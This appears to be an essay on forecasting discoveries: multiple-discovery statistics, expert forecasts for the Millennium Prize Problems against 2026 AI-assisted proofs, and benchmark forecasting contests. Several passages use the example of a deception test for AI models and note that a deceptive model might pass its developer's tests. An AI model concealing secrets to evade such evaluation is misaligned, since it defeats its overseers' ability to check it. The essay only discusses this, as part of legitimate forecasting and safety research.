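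Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, drew part of his evidence from the way scientists keep early work secret, publish too soon and fight over who was first. They would have much less reason to hurry if they believed that nobody else could make their discovery. Merton and Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that the subject merely bored him.

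This shows what scientists fear, but they may be wrong about how close their rivals are. Merton's claim is also very hard to refute, because a defender can say of any discovery made only once that someone else was about to make it. A fair test needs a record of what everyone in the field was working on at the time of the discovery, or a group of scientists who never heard about the discovery.

### Counting whole fields

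*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several studies that come close to such a test. In 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists and asked whether anyone had ever published their result before they could. Of these, 63% said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten to publication on any one project was about 2.5%.

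Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep better records. They normally submit each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently finished closely related work, even if one published much later. Between 1999 and 2017, this happened for 2.9% of proteins.

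The figure for patents is lower still. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, so when two people claimed the same invention, officials had to decide between them. They issued 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every case was a true multiple, these cases involved only about 0.02% of successful applications. The highest estimate, 5.6%, comes from a study of new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. It is probably too high because it includes authors who used their own new term in two papers in the same year.

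Merton could reply that all these studies only detect rivals who had nearly finished. It matters more for his theory whether someone else would have made the discovery later if the first group had given up. Clancy makes a rough estimate by treating the chance of losing the race as a hazard rate. If a project takes a year and someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. If projects take two years, the range rises to 74–82%. On these figures, if the first group gave up, most discoveries would still be unpublished 20 years later.

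This may underestimate the number of substitutes, because researchers often avoid a problem when they know a strong group is working on it. If that group stopped, others might start working on the problem.

Clancy's more important reservation is that the estimate treats all ideas alike. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using only information available before anyone started work on it. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more teams working on them, and the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concludes that ideas probably have plenty of potential discoverers when their importance is visible beforehand, but may have very few when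 it becomes clear only afterwards.

People can already see why a reliable test for deception in AI models matters, and several groups are working on one, so the failure of one group would probably not delay it by decades. But the test may depend on an obscure result about neural networks that hardly anyone is looking for. In that case, the number of people who want the test is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

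The First World War largely cut off scientists on opposing sides from one another. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences mostly stopped. Alessandro Iaria and two colleagues compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If the state of knowledge in 1914 had determined later research, the two sides should have kept working on much the same topics.

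The Cold War separated mathematicians for far longer. From the 1930s, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow that had no American equivalent. In 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. He had asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it, and then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that a well-informed person can go two decades without finding a result he wants, while people elsewhere already have much of what is needed. Clancy notes that it's far from clear that the end of the separation had a dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics.

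### Discoveries that nobody made

A catalogue also leaves out discoveries that were possible at the time but that nobody made. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a way to estimate how many there were. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. By chance, some apples are grabbed by several people, some by only one, and about 37% by nobody. If possible discoveries follow the same pattern, we can work out how many had one discoverer or none from how many had two or three.

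The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when the occurrences are independent and the average rate is fixed. If μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the share of possible discoveries with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Dividing P(3) by P(2) leaves μ/3. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and the remaining 17 had five or more. So μ/3 = 51/179, which makes μ about 0.855. The share of possible discoveries that nobody made in the period is then e^(−0.855), or about 43%, while 36% had one discoverer and 21% had more than one. There would have been about 1,150 possible discoveries, about 490 of them unmade.

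In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that if so many possible discoveries fail completely, scientific progress is largely a matter of chance, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion. In a later analysis of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he again found most support for chance, followed by the theory that discoveries are products of their time.

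The Poisson curve fits less well at the far end of Merton's list. With μ at 0.855, he should have found about 11 discoveries with four discoverers and two with five or more, but he found 17 of each. The ratio of P(4) to P(3) is μ/4, so the same method applied to Merton's quadruplets and triplets gives μ = 1.33. The share that nobody discovered then falls from 43% to 26%. Simonton could still report a good fit because most of the variation is in the drop from 179 doublets to 51 triplets, which the curve reproduces well.

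Merton and Barber probably missed some multiples too. Historians are more likely to record a discovery with six claimants than one with two, and Simonton thinks the lists may badly undercount multiples with few discoverers. If Merton found every triplet but only half the doublets, μ is about 0.43 and the share that nobody discovered rises to 65%.

A bigger problem is that some discoveries are much easier than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all possible discoveries have an average of 2 discoverers and the other half an average of 0.2. About 48% of all possible discoveries will then have no discoverer. But nearly all the doublets and triplets come from the easy half, so someone who applies Merton's ratio to the whole collection will get μ = 1.9 and conclude that only 15% were missed. Simonton later ran six simulations with different assumptions, for example about whether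 researchers hear of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made.

A forecaster most needs to know how likely a possible result is to arrive at all, and can't work that out from a list of results that arrived at least twice.

### Forty million papers

Li and colleagues tried to replace hand-made lists with citation data from more than 40 million journal articles. A computer can't easily tell whether two papers report the same discovery, so they used a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. The index is

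D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

D is close to 1 if later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the work it built on. It is negative if they usually cite the two together. Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high score has replaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs replaced candles. If several papers replace the same reference, they count as multiples.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. The group sizes had a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. They found the same pattern in Merton's list, in Simonton's and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, although funding and collaboration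 affect when they happen.

The long tail is convincing because it appears in four collections assembled in different ways, and there were already signs of it in Merton's own counts. It doesn't show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because a mixture of easy and hard discoveries would also produce a long tail, and many of the hard ones might never happen. All four collections also leave out failures.

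Li and colleagues also give weak evidence that a shared reference identifies a shared discovery. They show that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. But there are only 292 labels, some as broad as "Molecular Biology", and two papers in molecular biology can report completely different things. They also compare a paper with its reference, whereas their argument requires two papers that replaced the same reference to match each other.

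One of their examples illustrates the difficulty. They treat Alan Turing's paper on computability as a replacement for Kurt Gödel's on incompleteness, and Alonzo Church's 1936 work as an independent version of Turing's. Church and Turing did independently prove that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in formal logic, so this is a real multiple. But they answered a different question from Gödel's, and his theorem still holds. A third paper could draw mainly on Gödel, become more famous among its own readers and be unrelated to Church's or Turing's work.

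The index can also miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, consider two papers, A and B, that announce the same breakthrough and that later authors always cite together. If neither cites the other, both can score 1. If A adds a citation to B, every later paper that cites both counts as citing A along with one of its references, and A's score can fall to −1. Authors who learn of a rival's work just before publication often add such a citation.

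Kim and colleagues looked at the ten landmark papers on which the disruption index disagreed most with their own measure, which uses the wider citation network. Each paper reported a breakthrough that also appeared in another paper, though in some cases the same authors had written both. So Li and colleagues' method probably includes some papers that aren't multiples and misses some that are, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

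### From multiples to dates

If multiples are common among important discoveries, as Clancy thinks, a forecaster might infer that discoveries arrive soon after their last prerequisite is in place. The usual evidence for this is the short time between co-discoverers' findings.

In Ogburn and Thomas's list, about 124 of the 148 entries have a date for every claimant. In about 70% of those, the earliest and latest dates are no more than ten years apart, and in about 40% they are no more than one year apart. Some gaps are much longer. Pascal published a theorem about hexagons in 1639, and the last claimant listed for it derived it in 1820.

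*Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about simultaneous proofs, suggests a way to turn such gaps into a forecast. It applies the Poisson model to a single theorem, starting when researchers first conjecture it. If the people working on it produce proofs at a constant rate from then on, the average wait for the first proof equals the average gap between the first and the second. Short gaps between co-discoverers would then mean that the first discovery had also come quickly.

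News of the first discovery usually stops people from making the second. Suppose the true hazard rate is 5% a year, so the average wait is 20 years, but everyone hears of a discovery within two years and stops looking. Every gap in the catalogue will then be shorter than two years, with an average of about one. A forecaster who mistook this for the average wait would overestimate the hazard rate by a factor of 20. Most very short gaps may therefore reflect how fast news travels. The blog post's model assumes that researchers work in isolation, which was more realistic before email.

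The value of μ from Merton's list has a similar limitation. μ is the yearly rate of discovery multiplied by the number of years for which a discovery was possible and not yet widely known, and Merton didn't record that number of years. With a μ of 0.855, the chance of discovery reaches 50% after about 19 months if the number was two years, but after about 16 years if it was 20.

The argument about prerequisites works better when people can see the last prerequisite arrive. In January 1939, physicists learned that uranium nuclei could split. Anyone then had good grounds to predict that someone would soon look for the extra neutrons that Szilard's chain reaction needed, and by March teams in Paris and New York had both found them. In 1934, Szilard had no such grounds for predicting a date, because nobody knew that the crucial step would be fission.

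Ogburn had trouble naming the prerequisites even in hindsight. The aeroplane needed a light and powerful engine, but he couldn't explain why it hadn't come ten years earlier. He thought people had probably invented the wheel only once, although rolling logs and draught animals must have been available in more than one place. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is a harder case. He reported his results in 1865, and three botanists announced similar results in 1900. If the multiple of 1900 shows that the prerequisites had only then arrived, Mendel must have made the discovery without them.

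Merton was more careful than his slogan suggests. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that were "still poorly identified", and that historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed. Nobody could say how many scientists, of what ability, it would take to make a solution likely within a given time. A forecaster needs that information to estimate a hazard rate.

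One missing prerequisite for deception tests may be trustworthy examples, which Smith and colleagues found lacking. If someone produced a good collection of them, forecasters would be right to predict earlier dates. They should still allow for the possibility that the lack of examples was only a minor obstacle and that something nobody has identified is holding the work back.

Co-discoverers also share information, which makes a multiple weaker evidence than it appears. Before Watson and Crick built their model of DNA, Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs, and Crick had read a report containing Franklin's measurements. Li and colleagues nevertheless treat Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper as independent of Watson and Crick's. The two papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*, but they can't count as two separate signs that the discovery was due in 1953, because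 without Franklin's data both might have come later.

A recent example is from 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased AI models. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses, and these may be two related discoveries rather than one discovery made twice. Independence can also be disputed, as it is for the Navier–Stokes results of the same year.

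Even if neither company knew about the other's work, their models had learned from much of the same published mathematics and had become capable enough at about the same time. The missing prerequisite was most likely a good enough model. Forecasters can track the progress of models much more easily than they can guess which idea a mathematician will have next, so discoveries of this kind may be easier to forecast than those in the old catalogues. But forecasters would still need to know in advance how good a model has to be to make a particular discovery, and they can't learn that from the fact that two companies succeeded at about the same time.

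## Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. The other six included the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids.

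The Millennium Prize Problems are suited to forecasting because everyone knows what a solution has to establish. In 2025, a large panel of experts estimated the probability of a solution. A little over a year later, AI had played a major part in solving two of the six unsolved problems.

### How long famous conjectures last

A forecaster can start with how long conjectures usually stay open, before asking what difference AI makes. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, tried to measure this. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when that happened. They updated the list in 2020.

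The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator because the average age at which conjectures were solved would be misleading, as it leaves out those still open. Medical statisticians use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 conjectures were still open 50 years after being proposed, and that mathematicians solved one of them at that age. The estimated share of conjectures that stay open is then multiplied by 39/40. A conjecture that is 60 years old today and still unsolved counts as open up to the age of 60, then drops out of the calculation without counting as solved.

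The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, here

h = ln 2 / 117 ≈ 0.0059 per year

or about 0.6%. On this model the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was no more "due" in 2025 than a conjecture from the year before.

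For six problems over the 15 months from September 2025, the combined hazard is 6 × 0.0059 × 1.25 ≈ 0.044, so the chance of at least one solution is 1 − e^(−0.044), or about 4%. If the problems are independent, the chance of two or more solutions is about 0.08%.

Bergal warns of several biases. People may forget an old conjecture if nobody ever solves it, which would make the hazard rate look too high. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make the rate too low for conjectures in general. Few data points cover the last hundred years of the curve. The Clay Institute also chose its problems for their difficulty, so a rate based on all the conjectures Wikipedia mentions could be too high for them.

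Between 2000 and 2025, six of the institute's problems stayed open for all 25 years and the Poincaré conjecture for about two. That is one solution in 152 problem-years, or 0.66% per problem per year, which is very close to Bergal's rate. However, one solution is too little evidence to rule out a rate several times higher or lower.

### What the experts expected in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations. They asked the experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

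LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. It also covers 58 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The table compares the median expert forecast with the conjecture base rate and with the forecast of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP study and later explained his reasoning in public.

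| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture base rate, solution by anyone | 8% | 17% | 42% |
| Median expert, solution with AI | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, solution with AI | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was also about 20%. For the first two dates, the experts' median forecast was barely above the rate at which mathematicians had solved old conjectures without AI. Solutions by people alone didn't count in the experts' question, so they expected AI to make some difference, but mostly in the 2030s.

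The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave 95% or more and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less.

Experts with low forecasts often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They thought the rest needed new concepts, which the AI of the day could not produce. One mathematician contrasted the International Mathematical Olympiad, where gifted teenagers spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with problems that can take an entire career. Another expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. Experts with high forecasts replied that AI systems had just reached gold-medal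 standard at the Olympiad and were improving quickly, and that proofs are easy to verify. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes.

Mayland explained his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with a base rate, but didn't want to use one solution in 25 years, because mathematicians had been working on the problems for about a century on average. Counting a hundred years for each of the seven problems would give one solution in 700 problem-years, or 0.14% per problem per year. That rate is too low because the Clay Mathematics Institute picked only problems that were still unsolved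 in 2000, so the years before then couldn't have contained a solution, however easy the problems were.

The base rate had little influence on Mayland's answer anyway. He called Hassabis's remark the biggest factor, so much of his work was judging whether Hassabis was a serious person with inside knowledge or an executive promoting a product. He also thought very powerful AI was likely by 2040, and he warned himself against assuming that whatever people find hard must be hard for a machine. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it, since DeepMind's tools were not going to get worse.

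Metaculus users were considering a stricter question at the time, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires an AI that works without people and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033. It had moved to August 2035 by August 2025 and to December 2035 by June 2026. The expected date therefore moved two years later even though AI became much better at mathematics over that period. Fewer than 20 people had contributed at any of these points, so a few people joining or leaving could explain the change.

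### Two problems in one autumn

According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The result counted against the view that AI could only repeat known techniques, although the conjecture was far less famous than any of the Millennium problems.

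On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether the equations can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. OpenAI's system found a blowup, in which a vortex spirals inwards and stretches. TechSpot reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

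Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on a rival proof with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that critics accused OpenAI of bullying the pair. OpenAI published a solution first, which counts in its favour.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, which they had produced with a great deal of help from AI. They found a blowup with no outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI's blowup needs a smooth outside force, which the Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows.

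The dispute matters a lot for forecasts of who would solve the problem but much less for forecasts of when, because Buckmaster and Alpöge would probably still have solved it before the end of 2026 if OpenAI had never worked on it.

On the same day, Alpöge also announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the irregular spacing of the prime numbers to the zeta function. His hypothesis is that, apart from one well-understood family, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line. Hundreds of papers work out what follows if it is true.

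Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

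Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work to the right starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The final stretch therefore took about six weeks. The OpenAI result may have been the last prerequisite, as the discovery of fission was for Szilard's chain reaction, but a forecaster in August could not have known it was coming.

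### Forecasts from the last few weeks

Forecasters who were following these developments still didn't expect the Riemann proof so soon. In August, after Claude had made progress on a related question about primes, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recalls that about a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 as the date for a proof. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035.

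The Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July, so forecasters were moving in the right direction. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, and thinks they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

Superforecasters on the LEAP panel did better. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. At the old base rate, the chance of someone solving one of the five remaining problems between OpenAI's announcement and 31 December was about 0.9%. The superforecasters were still surprised, even though their forecast implied a rate at least ten times the historical one.

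Claude did much worse. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which it gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being resolved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At a hazard rate of 0.59% a year, the chance for one problem over 40 days is 0.065%, so Claude's answer was close to an estimate based on the conjecture data alone. Claude should not have stopped at that base rate in November 2026, because it came from the years before AI could do mathematics research. Mowshowitz adds that Claude should have treated the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a 40-day window when something has happened.

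### Why the answer for 2027 may still be no

The LEAP panel's organisers will answer the question yes only if, by the deadline, the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it.

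Mayland looked up the institute's rules. The institute recognises a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Recognition by the end of 2027 would therefore require publication by the end of 2025. This is why he gave the 2027 date only a 2% chance, although his probability for 2030 was twice the median expert's.

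Even if the two years ran from the day of the announcements, the earliest possible dates would be September 2028 for Navier–Stokes and November 2028 for Riemann. The dates may be later, because releasing Lean code isn't the same as publishing in a qualifying outlet. In late November 2026, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still listed the institute's recognition as outstanding. The institute could avoid the problem by saying publicly, before it awards any prize, that someone has found a solution, since the LEAP rules require only a report, not an award. Otherwise the answer for 2027 will be no, even though the proofs will have been out for more than a year.

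The answer for 2030 isn't certain either. Perelman was awarded the prize more than seven years after he published his proof. A similar delay for Navier–Stokes would put the award in late 2033.

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the 2027 question resolves no, Mayland will score 0.02² = 0.0004. Someone who gave 50% because they expected AI to solve one of the problems in 2026 will score 0.25 for misjudging the formal requirements, even though they were right about the mathematics.

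The two-year rule also makes the median forecast of 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. Many of the experts with low forecasts wrote that the rule made the earlier dates almost impossible regardless of what AI could do, but others may never have looked at it. The median therefore mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about a foundation's procedures, and nobody can now separate the two. A forecast about a deception test would have the same problem if it depended on a journal or standards body that takes years to decide.

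### What one outcome can show

Experts gave a 20% chance to an event that has since happened, at least in the ordinary sense of "solved". That doesn't refute their forecast, since about one in five events that well-calibrated experts put at 20% should happen.

The outcome shifts the odds between forecasters. Suppose someone found the median expert's 20% for 2030 and Mayland's 40% equally credible. A solution was twice as likely on Mayland's figure, so this person should now think there is a two-thirds probability that Mayland was the better guide. The shift is larger between the extremes of the panel, because an expert who gave 50% considered a solution five times as likely as one who gave 10% did.

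The early date is a little more evidence against the forecast. If the hazard rate is constant, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies only about a 5% chance in the first 15 months. That is a substantial miss, but someone who gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

The figure of one in 1,250 for two solutions assumes that the problems are independent, and they weren't, so two solutions are less damaging than that figure makes them look. An AI that can solve one of the problems has a much better chance with the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in September 2025 there was a 10% chance of such an AI arriving within 15 months, and that it would then have a 30% chance with each of the six problems. The chance of at least two solutions is then about 6%, more than 70 times the figure that assumes independence. The two proofs count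 most strongly against the assumption that each problem has its own small, fixed hazard rate. LEAP asked only about the first solution, so the panel never had to state whether it believed that.

Hassabis's remark was nearly right about which problem would be solved and when. A year and a half from January 2025 is July 2026, and OpenAI published in September. He was wrong about who would solve it, because OpenAI did so before DeepMind. Mayland's decision to give the remark so much weight looks good in hindsight. The remark's near accuracy suggests that people inside a laboratory can know things about timing that base rates don't capture. But this is only one remark, and people remember it because it came close. Testing whether such remarks are reliable would require a list of all dated promises by heads of AI companies.

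Forecasters can also update too much after a surprise. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie's observation that, within a week of the Riemann proof, bettors raised their estimate of the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction. P versus NP may be much harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or need a kind of idea that AI systems are still bad at finding. Contests about AI benchmarks produce many more scored forecasts, so they are a better way to find out whether experts are consistently too slow.

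### How far an alignment result resembles a proof

Bergal suggested that the conjecture data could help people estimate how long open theoretical problems in AI will take to solve, to the extent that these resemble problems in mathematics. Some alignment research does resemble mathematics. For example, a theorem about when a training method produces an honest model would have a precise statement, and Lean could check a proof of it. But most of what developers need cannot be stated and checked in this way.

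A computer could certify the Riemann proof because mathematicians had already agreed on a formal statement of the hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that after a Lean check, people must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. This was easy for Riemann, since the statement is short and number theorists know it well, but most of the difficulty with a deception test is confirming that it measures what people care about. Software can calculate whether a detector scores 0.9 on 13 models that researchers trained to keep secrets, but it can't establish whether a detector with that score will catch a model with secrets of its own.

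A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also cover every case and remain valid. A detector that works on every model in 2028 may fail on a new model in 2029, because experiments cover only the cases that someone tried. Forecasters would have to decide whether the milestone still counts after such a failure.

Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody yet understands. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran an independent check of Alpöge's code, and it finished without errors. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also offers a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of several AI systems. The draft depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so readers have to rely on the Lean code for those parts. They can rely on it because checking the code doesn't require understanding the argument. A company that used an alignment method nobody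 understood could rely only on its own tests, and a deceptive model might pass them.

Whether an answer can be checked automatically also affects when a problem is solved. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard those that fail, without waiting for a person to judge them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, reacted to the Riemann proof by predicting that the methods behind it would make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If so, the hazard rate should rise sharply for alignment milestones that can be scored automatically, and much less for those that depend on human judgement. Anyone who applies the speed-up in mathematics to alignment as a whole will expect a solution too soon.

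Some people responded to the proof by suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, another AI safety advocate, who granted the point but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Researchers can test a new algorithm by measuring how well the resulting model performs, but they have no equally direct way to measure whether the model is honest. The same advance could therefore bring very capable systems years closer but a dependable deception test only months closer.

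## Contests to forecast AI benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks measured capability and the fourth measured robustness, which matters for safety, so the contest can show whether people forecast the two equally well.

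### Steinhardt's contest

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of specialised subjects, from high-school to professional level, on which guessing scores 25%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos.

The robustness benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Ordinary image classifiers label nearly all of them correctly. In the robustness test, an attacker changes each pixel's brightness values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, choosing the changes most likely to fool the classifier. People usually don't notice the difference. The score is the share of altered photographs that the classifier still labels correctly.

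The forecasters used Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The table compares their central forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

All three capability scores beat the forecasts, while the robustness score fell below its forecast. The MATH and MMLU scores were outside the ranges the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The robustness score was inside its range, so that error was much less serious.

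The size of the MATH miss is partly a coincidence. Google released its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the same forecasters had expected about 52% in June 2025, so Minerva almost reached that score three years early.

Low payouts, which averaged about $20 per question, may have contributed, as may Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% by 2026.

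In the second year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in advance, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other people's. In June 2023, the MATH record was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again far too low, but its MATH forecast was good.

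He also looked at a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted the 2024 scores. Those scores weren't in yet, so he compared the predictions with the latest Metaculus forecast, and the experts' were closer. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. They had apparently missed the news about Minerva.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt's contest as evidence that experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, but the evidence about experts is weaker than this implies. Steinhardt based his first-year impression of experts on informal conversations, and when experts made formal forecasts in the second year, they did fairly well. He suspects they did better because they made more effort and because the experts willing to record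 a forecast were more likely to be right.

### The survey of 2025 forecasts

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a larger survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results. Most respondents were junior people with some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was much more bullish than the general public.

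| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
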